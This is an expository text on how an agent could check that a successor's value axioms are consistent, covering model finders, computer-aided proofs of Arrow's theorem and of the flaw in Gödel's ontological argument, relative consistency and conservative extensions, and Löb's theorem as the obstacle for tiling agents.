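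The main difficulty is the number of formulas. An axiom with k variables has sᵏ instances in a domain of size s, so transitivity alone has 1,000 instances when there are ten outcomes. Paradox splits long formulas into pieces with fewer variables, and it reuses what the SAT solver derived at one domain size when it moves to the next. Renumbering ten outcomes can also turn one model into as many as 3,628,800 versions that differ only in their labels, so Paradox adds formulas that exclude many of them.

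Claessen and Sörensson tested Paradox on TPTP, a standard library of problems for automated provers. It solved 90% of the satisfiable problems with a limit of two minutes for each. They also used an older version to look for a counterexample to a conjecture in combinatory logic, a theory of functions. In nine hours it ruled out counterexamples with up to ten elements, where the previous record was seven, but it didn't rule out larger ones.

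### Arrow's theorem from its smallest case

Model finding has already exposed conflicts between axioms about value. Suppose a designer wants a successor to rank outcomes for a group of people, using each person's own ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that three modest requirements on such a method conflict if there are at least two people and at least three outcomes:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks a above b, the group ranking does too.
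- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the group ranks a above b depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No dictator: the group ranking doesn't always copy one particular person's.

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, found a new proof of Arrow's theorem in which a computer handles the smallest case, with two people and three outcomes. They proved by hand that if a method met all three requirements in a larger case, some method would also meet them in this one.

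To remove an outcome, Tang and Lin put it at the bottom of everyone's ranking, apply the original method and delete it from the group ranking. To remove a person, they make that person copy someone else's ranking. Both changes preserve unanimity and independence, and Tang and Lin showed that with a suitable choice of outcome or person, the smaller method has no dictator either. Repeating these steps shrinks a counterexample of any finite size to the smallest case.

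In the smallest case, two people rank three outcomes. Each person can rank them in 6 ways, so there are 36 combinations of rankings. A method assigns one of 6 group rankings to each combination, which gives 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible methods. Tang and Lin's first program filled in the 36 group rankings one at a time and backtracked whenever a choice violated unanimity or independence, so it didn't have to try every method. In less than a second it found that exactly two methods meet both requirements, and each makes one person a dictator.

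Tang and Lin then wrote the requirements as a propositional problem with 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses ("or" statements). A SAT solver showed in less than a second that no values satisfy all the clauses. They also dropped unanimity and found that only 94 methods satisfy independence. This led them to a new theorem about what independence alone implies, from which Arrow's theorem follows.

The computer's result covers every finite case only because of the two steps proved by hand. They serve the same purpose as the size bound for the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, which guarantees that the agent doesn't have to check larger structures. Without them, a search through larger and larger groups would never finish.

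The general theorem is awkward to state in first-order logic. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) says that it needs a separate formulation for each number of people, and reports that attempts to prove it with a first-order prover failed beyond minimal cases. Compactness explains part of the difficulty, since it prevents first-order axioms from saying that there are finitely many people without setting a maximum. Finiteness matters because, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970, the three requirements are compatible if there are infinitely many people. First-order axioms that leave the number of people open are therefore consistent, like V1, but a search for a finite model will never succeed. An agent might eventually prove that these axioms have a model, even though the method they describe is impossible for any real population.

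*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) applies the approach to a different problem, extending a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets of objects. It gives a general result that reduces larger cases to small ones for a wide class of axioms, so each theorem doesn't need new proof steps. A SAT solver confirmed the smallest case of a known theorem by Kannai and Peleg in about five seconds. The program then checked many combinations of axioms for conflicts. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a review of this work and of Tang and Lin's, counts 84 results, some new.

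### The contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument

Gödel himself wrote down inconsistent axioms about value. In a manuscript dated 1970, he tried to prove that God exists from axioms about which properties are "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense. The logician Dana Scott presented a slightly different version in a seminar, and that version circulated widely. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction in Gödel's axioms until the automated prover LEO-II found it in 2013.

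Three of the axioms are enough for the contradiction:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The trouble comes from Gödel's definition of an essence, which his definition of necessary existence uses. In the manuscript, a property is an essence of a being if it necessarily implies every property that the being has. The definition doesn't require the being to have that property. A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

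Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, trace the contradiction to a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. Such a property trivially implies every other property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of every being. A being with necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself. So nothing can have necessary existence, and it too trivially implies every property. But necessary existence is positive, so every property and its negation are positive, which contradicts the first axiom.

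Scott's version adds a few symbols to the definition, so that a property can be an essence of a being only if the being has that property. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything, and the argument above fails. Scott thought the addition was natural and didn't know that it removed a contradiction. According to Benzmüller and Scott, the philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that without this requirement the empty property would be an essence of everything, and that this had undesirable consequences, but he did not point out the inconsistency.

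Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo ran both kinds of search in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*. The model finder Nitpick took about seven seconds to find a model of Scott's axioms. For the version without the extra requirement, LEO-II found a contradiction in 7.5 seconds when given a selection of the axioms and definitions, but ran out of time when given the full set. Extra axioms can never remove a contradiction, but they gave the prover more to search through. An agent that checks a long list of axioms together may therefore miss a contradiction that it would find by checking part of the list.

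The computer's proof also took a long time to understand. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle before they could present it in a way people could easily follow.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, proved the inconsistency again in Lean, a different proof assistant. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. Besides the three axioms above, this proof assumes only that there is at least one possible world. If there were none, statements about all worlds would be trivially true, and the axioms would be consistent.

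Benzmüller also turned the steps of these arguments into 294 test problems for automated provers, all of them provable. Six provers together solved 227 in ten seconds each and only 232 in sixty, leaving 62 unproved. The problems are harder than the steps in the original argument, because the provers couldn't use results proved earlier. Still, the experiment shows that an agent may learn little from a prover's failure to find a proof, including a proof of a contradiction.

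These arguments use higher-order modal logic, in which "every" can range over properties and sentences can express necessity and possibility. Because this goes beyond first-order logic, the distinction between general models and full semantics applies, but it doesn't affect either result here. A correct proof of a contradiction rules out models of both kinds. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) points out that finite models of higher-order logic are also models under full semantics, so a finite model found by Nitpick shows that the axioms have a model under either semantics.

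The models can be very simple. When Benzmüller and Scott repaired Gödel's definition, Nitpick found a model with one possible world and one being, which is God-like. This is enough to show that the repaired axioms are consistent.

### Checking ethical theories

Researchers have used the same tools on ethical theories. Nitpick works much like Paradox. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains that Nitpick uses a library called Kodkod to translate a higher-order problem into one for a SAT solver.

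*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalises a version of Immanuel Kant's universal law, which prohibits acting on a maxim that can't be made universal. Nitpick first found a small counterexample showing that the law does not follow from the underlying logic of obligation, so it has to be added as an axiom. Nitpick then found a model of the logic with this axiom, containing one possible world and two subjects, which shows that the law is consistent with the logic.

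*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) studies logics of conditional obligation that rest on a relation of betterness, like ≻, between possible worlds. Nitpick found 40 models and counterexamples in 15 seconds. Automated provers took 95 seconds to prove 34 formulas and 6 implications between properties of betterness. For a designer choosing value axioms, such results show which conditions on "better" follow from others and which are independent.

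In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), Nitpick found a model with three possible worlds for a formal account of legal values such as utility and equality. Isabelle can run a prover, a search for models and a search for counterexamples in parallel, which is a practical form of the two-sided search. The paper gives this as one reason the system usually answers quickly even though higher-order logic is undecidable.

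Automated provers can expose problems in an ethical argument even if its axioms are consistent. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme principle of morality, and reports that provers helped to reveal hidden issues in it.

Much of the newest work still relies on Isabelle to find models. Lean has no model finder, so Benzmüller could only record the original 65 Nitpick runs as comments in the Lean version. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a companion paper that settles open questions about the ontological argument, also depends on Isabelle's model finder for every refutation. Lean can check a model that somebody supplies, which is usually much easier than finding one.

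The successful checks of ethical theories involve models with only a few worlds and individuals. If a designer added the axioms of PA so that the successor could count the people an act affects, the theory would no longer have a finite model. Nitpick can sometimes work with a finite fragment of an infinite model, but Isabelle's logic already assumes that infinite structures exist, so such a check relies on the checker's own background theory.

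## Building the successor's model inside the agent's own theory

When neither search ends, the agent may still be able to prove in T that S has a model. The agent cannot list an infinite structure element by element, but it can describe one with a formula. Suppose T is a theory of numbers and B(x, y) is one of its formulas. If T proves all three axioms of V1 with B(x, y) in place of x ≻ y, then the numbers, with the relation that B defines, are a model of V1.

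The agent can derive such a formula mechanically from a proof of Con(S), or get one by choosing meanings for the successor's symbols and proving the successor's axioms under those meanings.

### From a proof of consistency to a model

The first way relies on the arithmetised completeness theorem. If T contains PA and proves Con(S), then T can define a model of S by arithmetical formulas. Bernays published a version in 1939, in the second volume of his textbook with Hilbert. According to Dean, this version covered finite lists of axioms and carried out Gödel's completeness proof inside arithmetic. In *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016), Joosten also mentions early work by Hao Wang and credits Solomon Feferman with the first fully formalised version. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) recounts how Wang and Georg Kreisel used the theorem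 to turn paradoxes into undecidability results.

Modern versions use Henkin's construction. No program can carry out its step of accepting each sentence that keeps the theory consistent, but T only has to define the result and prove things about it:

- The names that make up the model are strings of symbols, so T can code them as numbers. "x codes a name" is then an arithmetical formula, and it defines the domain.
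- A single number can also code a string of yes-or-no decisions on the first n sentences of the list. Call a string correct if it has a "yes" exactly where the sentence is consistent with S, the witness axioms and the sentences accepted earlier. Arithmetic can express consistency, so it can express correctness too.
- T proves by induction that there is exactly one correct string of each length, and that the accepted sentences are always consistent with S. The induction starts from Con(S), and this is the only place where the proof needs it.
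- B(x, y) is the formula "some correct string accepts the sentence x ≻ y".

For each axiom of S, T then proves that the axiom is true when "better" means B and the variables range over names. The argument goes from simple sentences to complex ones, as in Henkin's proof. Dean notes that PA has more induction than this requires, since IΣ1, which has induction axioms only for Σ1 formulas, is enough.

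Joosten gives a version of the theorem in which T also proves, for every sentence φ, "if S proves φ, then φ is true in the constructed model". This resembles the reflection schema, which would let the agent trust whatever its successor proves. But in the constructed model "better" means B, which depends on the order of a list of sentences, so the agent learns only that φ is true under that reading.

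Con(S) has been proved for some substantial theories. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes that PA proves the consistency of IΣ1. Dean reports that primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, proves the consistency of several sets of Hilbert's axioms for geometry, even though these have only infinite models. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof in Lean that PA is consistent. Lean's own logic is far stronger than PA.

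### A model that no program can compute

The formula B determines which outcomes are better, but in general a program can only guess the answers and revise them. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (Pakhomov, 2022) describes the procedure. At stage j, the program goes down a list of sentences and accepts each one unless a search of j steps finds a contradiction with those already accepted. At the next stage it starts again, searching j + 1 steps for each sentence.

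The answer for the first sentence can change only once, from yes to no. When it changes, the program has to recompute every later answer. The first two answers, taken together, can therefore change up to three times, and the first ten up to 1,023 times. Each answer eventually stops changing, but the program can't detect when that has happened. Logicians call a relation Δ2 ("delta-two") if a program can settle it this way.

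Bernays conjectured that some consistent sentence has no model whose relations a program can compute. Dean describes how later work confirmed this. In 1957 Hilary Putnam showed that some finite lists of axioms have no model whose relations are all Σ1 or Π1. In 1958 Michael Rabin gave a finite list of set theory axioms that has no model on the natural numbers in which a program can even list the pairs where one element is a member of the other. Every consistent theory does have a Δ2 model, so Dean concludes that once we know a theory is consistent, proving that it has a model is as easy as it could be.

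Successors that reason in PA face a related problem. The standard model of PA is computable, since programs can add and multiply ordinary numbers. But by compactness PA also has nonstandard models, which contain elements larger than every ordinary number. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition and multiplication in any of these. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) describes the standard model as the only countable computable model of PA.

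The proof uses the fact that no program can answer yes or no for every program while always answering yes for those that stop with output 0 and no for those that stop with output 1. In a nonstandard model, let N be one of the extra elements, and let m be the product of the eth primes for every e below N such that program e outputs 0 within N steps. Then the eth prime divides m if program e really outputs 0, and doesn't divide m if it really outputs 1.

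If a program could compute addition and multiplication in the model, it could divide m by the e-th prime and use the remainder to separate the two groups. *First-order logic in the Medvedev lattice* (2014) uses a proof of this kind.

The model of PA that comes from a proof of Con(PA) is always nonstandard. An arithmetical formula defines the set of accepted sentences. If the model were an exact copy of the ordinary numbers, that formula would define exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no arithmetical formula can do. An agent that obtained its successor's arithmetic this way would therefore have a model in which it could not compute sums and products.

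Tennenbaum's result depends on a theory's basic vocabulary. Pakhomov constructs a theory that has a computable nonstandard model and is equivalent to PA, meaning that each theory can define the other's vocabulary and prove the other's axioms. The same technique works for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, provided ZF is consistent. It replaces "x is a member of y" with a three-place relation R, where x is a member of y exactly when R(x, y, z) is true for every z. A program can decide whether R holds for any three elements of the model, but confirming membership this way would require checking infinitely many values of z.

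We can also measure how far the completeness theorem goes beyond computation by the axioms its proof requires. *The interpretability logic of all reasonable arithmetical theories* (2020) describes Henkin's set of sentences as a path through a binary tree. At each sentence, the tree splits into one branch for accepting it and one for rejecting it. A program can cut off a branch once it derives a contradiction from the decisions along that branch. If S is consistent, the tree is infinite, and an infinite path through it gives a decision on every sentence.

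Weak König's lemma is the principle that every infinite tree of this kind has an infinite path. Stephen Kleene showed that even a computable infinite tree of this kind may have no computable infinite path. Dean reports that, for theories whose axioms a program can list, the completeness theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over a weak base theory that guarantees the existence of little more than computable sets. Adding the lemma to that base theory doesn't let it prove the consistency of any theory that primitive recursive arithmetic can't already prove consistent. An agent can therefore accept the completeness theorem without assuming much more, but doing so won't help it prove Con(S).

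### Choosing a translation

A simpler model is often available if the agent chooses the formula itself. For V1, it can read outcomes as numbers and "better" as "greater". In PA, "x is greater than y" is the formula ∃z (x = y + z′). Putting this in place of x ≻ y turns the axioms of V1 into three sentences about numbers:

- No number is greater than itself.
- If x is greater than y and y is greater than z, then x is greater than z.
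- Every number has a greater one.

PA proves all three. The last is true because x′ is greater than x.

This is an interpretation of V1 in PA. In Joosten's definition, a translation consists of a formula that picks out the objects the variables of S range over (here, all numbers) and a formula for each relation symbol of S. The translation keeps words such as "and" and "not", and restricts "every" and "some" to the chosen objects. It is an interpretation of S in T if T proves the translation of every axiom of S.

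Joosten shows how to turn any proof from S, step by step, into a proof of the translated conclusion from the translated axioms. The translation of "A and not-A" is still a contradiction, so a contradiction in S would produce one in T. This argument only involves rearranging finite strings of symbols, so a weak theory of arithmetic can prove "if T is consistent, then S is consistent". Logicians call this a proof of relative consistency. If S has infinitely many axioms, the weak theory must also prove that T proves every translated axiom.

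A failed translation doesn't show that S is inconsistent. Suppose we add to V0 only the axiom that some outcome has none better. Reading "better" as "greater" fails because every number has a greater one, but reading it as "less" works because no number is less than 0.

If S has finitely many axioms, the agent can search through all translations and all proofs from T. If T interprets S, this search will eventually find an interpretation, even when S has no finite model. The search will succeed for V1 but can't succeed for every consistent theory, because satisfiability is undecidable.

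Hilbert and Bernays remarked that reading axioms like those of V1 as statements about numbers only reduces the question of their consistency to the consistency of number theory. Dean suggests that this may be an overstatement, since weak axioms can have more direct consistency proofs. PA proves Con(V1), because the proofs of the three translated axioms use only finitely many axioms of PA, and Joosten notes that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. The same argument works for any finite list of axioms that PA interprets.

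Interpretations can also connect theories about different subjects. In 1937 Wilhelm Ackermann interpreted set theory without infinite sets in PA, by treating each number as the set of exponents used when it is written as a sum of distinct powers of 2. For example, 13 is 2³ + 2² + 2⁰, so it stands for the set whose members are 0, 2 and 3. An agent that reasons only in PA could use this interpretation to check a successor that reasons about finite sets of people.

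Gödel gave the best-known relative consistency proof in 1938, for the axiom of choice. The axiom states that for any collection of nonempty sets, some function picks one member from each. Within ZF, Gödel defined the constructible sets, which are built in stages. Each stage adds only sets that a formula can define from the stage before. The translation keeps "member of" unchanged and replaces "every set" with "every constructible set".

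ZF proves the translation of each of its own axioms. It also proves the translation of the axiom of choice, because it can order the constructible sets by stage and definition, and a function can then pick the earliest member of each nonempty set. A contradiction in ZFC would therefore give one in ZF. If ZF is consistent, it still can't prove Con(ZFC), because it would then prove its own consistency.

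### Adding new value vocabulary

Suppose S keeps all the axioms of T and only adds a new word, such as "better", with axioms about it. The agent can then ask that S be a conservative extension of T, meaning that S proves nothing in the old vocabulary that T doesn't already prove. This is a stronger condition than relative consistency.

For example, let T be PA, and let S be PA plus the axioms of V1 and induction axioms for formulas that contain ≻, with numbers standing for outcomes. We translate ≻ ("better") as "greater" and leave everything else unchanged. PA proves the translated axioms of V1, and each new induction axiom becomes one that PA already has.

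The translation doesn't change sentences that don't contain ≻, so it turns any proof of such a sentence in S into a proof of the same sentence in PA. The successor therefore can't prove anything about numbers that the present agent couldn't prove. In particular, it can't prove 0 = 0′ unless PA does, so S is consistent if PA is.

The easiest new words to check are those with explicit definitions. If S adds "x is better than y" as an abbreviation for "x is greater than y", we can replace the abbreviation wherever it appears. Pakhomov calls this kind of theory a definitional extension. The axioms of V1, however, don't determine which numbers are better than which others.

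Two axioms can each be conservative over PA without being conservative together. Let A be an arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't prove. One designer adds the axiom "erasing the agent's memory is permissible", and another adds "if erasing the agent's memory is permissible, then A". Each axiom is conservative on its own, since we can satisfy the first by reading "permissible" as true of every act and the second by reading it as true of no act. Together they prove A.

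Conservativity also puts no limit on conclusions in the new vocabulary. If S adds V0 and the axiom that 1 is better than 0 to PA, it is a conservative extension of PA. It would still be conservative if the axiom were that 0 is better than 1. An agent choosing between these outcomes would act in opposite ways under the two theories, although neither proves any arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't.

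### DOLCE in 38 parts

Conservative extensions can help when a set of axioms is too large to check all at once. *A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE* (Kutz and Mossakowski, 2011) applies them to DOLCE, a first-order theory with a few hundred axioms about very general notions such as object, process, part and quality. Theories like this, called foundational ontologies, provide common concepts for more specialised ones. Another ontology, SUMO, has several thousand axioms, and automated provers had already found contradictions in it.

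Model finders failed to produce a model of the whole DOLCE theory after several weeks of computation. Even for two fairly small groups of its axioms, they found no models with more than four basic parts.

Kutz and Mossakowski divided the task into 38 parts. The first was to find a model of the axioms about intervals of time, which a model finder could do directly. Each of the other 37 was to prove that any model of certain earlier axioms can be extended to satisfy some new ones. Such a proof is enough to show that the extension is conservative, because a sentence in the old vocabulary that is false in some model of the earlier axioms remains false in the extended model.

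No program can confirm conservativity in every case where it holds, so they relied on sufficient conditions, such as explicit definitions for the new words. A prover could then check many of the steps.

The model for each part could rely on the axioms of the earlier parts but not on the details of any particular model, so one part's model can be replaced without redoing the rest. The proof also combines separately built models at 18 points, and a program called HETS checked that these models agree on the vocabulary they share.

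The main difficulty was finding a good division. The first attempt followed DOLCE's own structure and failed at a late stage, because axioms about dependence link many categories. Kutz and Mossakowski had to start with narrow categories, such as societies, and work up to broader ones.

DOLCE also requires any two objects to have a sum, a whole made up of both. Even if any two societies have a sum and any two physical objects do too, combining the two categories doesn't provide a sum of a society and a physical object. The proof puts these mixed sums in a category that DOLCE reserves for them.

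Processes have no such category. The sum of an event and a state has to count as one or the other, so Kutz and Mossakowski assigned these sums arbitrarily. This was enough to prove consistency, but they noted that some might see it as a flaw in DOLCE's design. A search that only returned a model would probably not have revealed the problem.

They also warn that DOLCE has trivial models in which most categories are empty. Similarly, a designer who wants to know whether a successor's value axioms allow for people with conflicting interests needs a model that contains such people.

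### The assumption that remains

For an agent with a rich theory, translation is the most usable form of the test. It produces a finite proof that a program can check, and it works even if S has only infinite models. It also gives the successor's words a definite meaning that the agent can examine. S can be as strong as T, whereas the other route requires T to prove Con(S). Some provers accept only successors that are conservative in this sense.

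But a translation shows only that if T is consistent, so is S. If T is inconsistent, it proves the translated axioms of every theory, so it interprets even the contradictory theory V2. The sentence "if T is consistent, then V2 is consistent" would then be true only because T is inconsistent.

An agent that acts on what it proves from T already runs the risk that T is inconsistent, and switching to S doesn't increase that risk. Anyone deciding whether to run the agent at all needs a separate reason to believe Con(T), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T that contains PA can't prove Con(T).

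## Why an agent cannot certify axioms as strong as its own

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from three facts about provability and a self-referential sentence. So does Löb's theorem, a more general result that limits when an agent can conclude that φ is true because a successor has proved φ.

Let T be a theory that contains PA. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026), in *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, state the three facts, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

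- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(φ).
- D2: T proves that if Prov_T(φ) and Prov_T(φ → ψ), then Prov_T(ψ).
- D3: T proves that if Prov_T(φ), then Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)).

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because T proves that adding the line ψ after a proof of φ and a proof of φ → ψ gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 stated and proved inside T.

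None of the conditions allows a step from Prov_T(φ) to φ itself. That step is the reflection schema.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness proof uses a sentence equivalent to the claim that T does not prove it. Henkin later asked about a sentence equivalent to the claim that T *does* prove it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts how this question led to Löb's theorem, published in 1955:

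If T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. If H is equivalent in T to Prov_T(H), then T proves Prov_T(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, and H is true.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". To construct it, let F(x) be the formula "if T proves the sentence we get by putting the number x into formula number x, then φ", and let f be the code number of F. Then F(f) is about the sentence we get by putting f into formula number f. Since formula number f is F, that sentence is F(f) itself. We can therefore take F(f) as ψ, and T proves that ψ is equivalent to Prov_T(ψ) → φ.

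Suppose T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ. Writing Prov for Prov_T, the proof goes as follows:

1. T proves ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. T proves Prov(ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ)), by D1.
3. T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ), by D2.
4. T proves Prov(ψ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ)), by D2 again.
5. T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)), by D3.
6. T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves Prov(ψ) → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
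8. T proves ψ, because ψ is equivalent to the sentence in line 7.
9. T proves Prov(ψ), by D1.
10. T proves φ, from lines 7 and 9.

For example, suppose PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove Goldbach's conjecture. So proving in PA that a future PA proof of the conjecture would be reliable is no easier than proving the conjecture itself.

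Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is the sentence 0 = 0′. T proves that 0 = 0′ is false, so in T the sentence Prov_T(0 = 0′) → 0 = 0′ is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 0′", which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 0′ and is inconsistent.

Suzuki and Yokoyama note that T itself can prove that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). An agent therefore has no reason for alarm if it fails to prove its own consistency, but it would if it succeeded, because its axioms would then be inconsistent.

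The theorem applies only if a program can list the axioms of T. Suzuki and Yokoyama describe a sound theory, essentially due to Niebergall, that proves its own consistency, but no program can list its axioms, so no software agent could use it as its theory. Even this theory can't prove that all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" are true.

### Weaker, equal and stronger successors

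These results limit which successors an agent can certify. Suppose T proves that every theorem of T is also a theorem of S. If T also proves Con(S), then T proves Con(T), because a contradiction in T would also be a contradiction in S. T is then inconsistent.

An agent that reasons in T also can't prove that S is consistent if S uses a different vocabulary but T proves that S interprets T. In that case, T proves that a contradiction in T would give one in S, so a proof in T that S is consistent would give a proof in T that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if T is consistent. For example, the theory of finite sets that Ackermann interpreted in PA can define the natural numbers and prove the axioms of PA about them. An agent that reasons in PA therefore can't prove that this theory is consistent, although it can prove that the theory is consistent if PA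 is.

Three examples show what a consistent T can prove about different successors:

| Strength of S | Example | What T proves about S |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than T | T is ZFC and S is PA | S has a model, so Con(S) |
| Equal to T | T is PA and S is PA with the axioms of V1 | If T is consistent, so is S, but not Con(S) |
| Stronger than T | T is PA and S is PA with the axiom Con(PA) | Neither of these |

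ZFC can define the set of natural numbers and prove that every axiom of PA is true in it, so it proves that PA has a model. *Set theory for category theory* (2008) points out that if one theory proves that another has a model, the first is stronger in a precise sense.

A parent and a successor can't certify each other. Suppose T proves Con(S) and S proves Con(T), and both contain PA. If T were inconsistent, S would prove that it was, because PA is enough to check any particular proof. But S also proves Con(T), so S would be inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in T. Since T proves Con(S), it would also prove Con(T), and T would be inconsistent.

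In the second example, the difficulty comes from PA rather than the value axioms. PA proves that V1 alone is consistent, but it can't prove that PA and V1 together are consistent, because that would also prove Con(PA). If a designer wants the successor to combine its value axioms with all the arithmetic its parent uses, the parent can at best prove relative consistency.

PA can't prove even the relative consistency of the stronger successor. If PA proved "if PA is consistent, then PA with the axiom Con(PA) is consistent", the successor would prove this too. Since Con(PA) is one of its axioms, the successor would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Someone who trusts PA has good reason to accept Con(PA) as a further axiom, but an agent that accepts only what it can prove in PA can't justify adding it.

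### Asking for a model instead

If T is strong enough to prove the completeness theorem, an agent cannot avoid these limits by looking for a model of S instead of a proof of Con(S), because T proves that "S has a model" and Con(S) are equivalent. Suzuki and Yokoyama restate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in terms of models: if a suitable theory T has a model, then T has a model in which the sentence "T has no model" is true.

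Other proofs work with models throughout. Petr Vopěnka published one for set theory in 1966, and Jech's *On Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gave a very short one in 1994. Jech proves that set theory, if consistent, can't prove that set theory has a model. "Set theory" here means any version with finitely many axioms, such as von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory, which proves the same theorems about sets as ZFC.

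If M and N are models of set theory, write M < N if some element of N is a structure that is an exact copy of M. Two facts about this relation do most of the work:

- A sentence is true in M exactly when it is true in N that the copy of M satisfies the sentence.
- If M₁ < M₂ and M₂ < M₃, then M₁ < M₃.

Jech then uses self-reference to construct a sentence λ. Set theory proves that λ is equivalent to the claim that every model M has a model N < M in which λ is false. By the two facts above, λ is true in a model M exactly when every M₁ < M has an M₂ < M₁ in which λ is false.

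Now suppose set theory proves that set theory has a model. Then there is a model. Since every theorem is true in every model, each model M also has some N < M. The contradiction comes from asking whether λ is true:

- Suppose λ is true. Take any model M₁. Some M₂ < M₁ makes λ false. So there is an M₃ < M₂ such that λ is true in every model M₄ < M₃. But since λ is true, some M₄ < M₃ must make λ false.
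- Suppose λ is false. Then there is a model M₁ such that λ is true in every model below M₁. Take M₂ < M₁ and M₃ < M₂. Since λ is true in M₂, some M₄ < M₃ makes λ false. But M₄ < M₁, so λ is true in M₄.

We can carry out both arguments in set theory. So if set theory proves that it has a model, it also proves a contradiction.

If S has infinitely many axioms, an agent might be able to prove that a structure M satisfies any one axiom we name, and still be unable to prove that M is a model of S. *Set theory for category theory* gives an odd example of such a theory, ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this theory is consistent if ZFC is.

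For any particular number k, ZFC proves that its first k axioms have a model. Let T be ZFC plus the statement that ZFC is inconsistent. T proves that some finite set of ZFC's axioms has no model, so it proves that there is a largest n for which the first n axioms have one. Let M be a model of those n axioms. T also proves that the first 1,000 axioms have a model, so it proves that n is at least 1,000 and that axiom 1,000 is true in M. The same argument works for any axiom of ZFC we choose. Yet T proves that M is not a model of ZFC, because it proves that ZFC has no models. To verify that a structure is a model of the successor's axioms S, an agent therefore needs a single proof that covers all of them at once.

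The same limit applies to an agent that reasons only about numbers. Henryk Kotlarski adapted Jech's proof to PA by replacing models with complete consistent extensions of PA. Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic*, stayed closer to Jech's proof. They represent a model by the set of formulas true in it, and consider models for which this set has a definition of the form "there is a number x such that every number y passes a certain check". They prove, without formalising the completeness theorem in PA, that PA can neither prove nor refute that PA has such a model.

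A designer might want a more specific kind of model, such as one whose numbers are exactly the ordinary ones. Logicians call this an ω-model ("omega-model") when the theory is about numbers and sets of numbers. Suzuki and Yokoyama describe a theorem of John Steel that applies to any such theory T that includes a system called ACA₀. If T has an ω-model that a single set of numbers can encode, then it has another in which "T has no such ω-model" is true. So T can't prove that it has an ω-model of this encodable kind. Suzuki and Yokoyama give a single proof that covers this result and similar ones for models that must also be correct on certain statements about sets.

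### Handing a goal to a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse, and its goal G is that the plants never freeze. It performs an act only after proving from T that the act achieves G. It is considering a faster successor, which would perform an act only after proving from S that the act achieves G. To approve this successor, the agent would like to argue as follows:

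1. If the successor performs an act b, then S proves that b achieves G.
2. If S proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
3. So if the successor performs an act b, then b achieves G.

The agent can prove the first line in T by examining the successor's code. The second line is the reflection schema for S, applied to sentences about acts and the goal.

When S is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem makes the second line useless. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves that this act achieves G, then it does", then T also proves that the act achieves G. This holds for any act, even opening all the vents on a January night. So if T proved the second line for all acts, it would prove that every act achieves G, and the agent would accept any act. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

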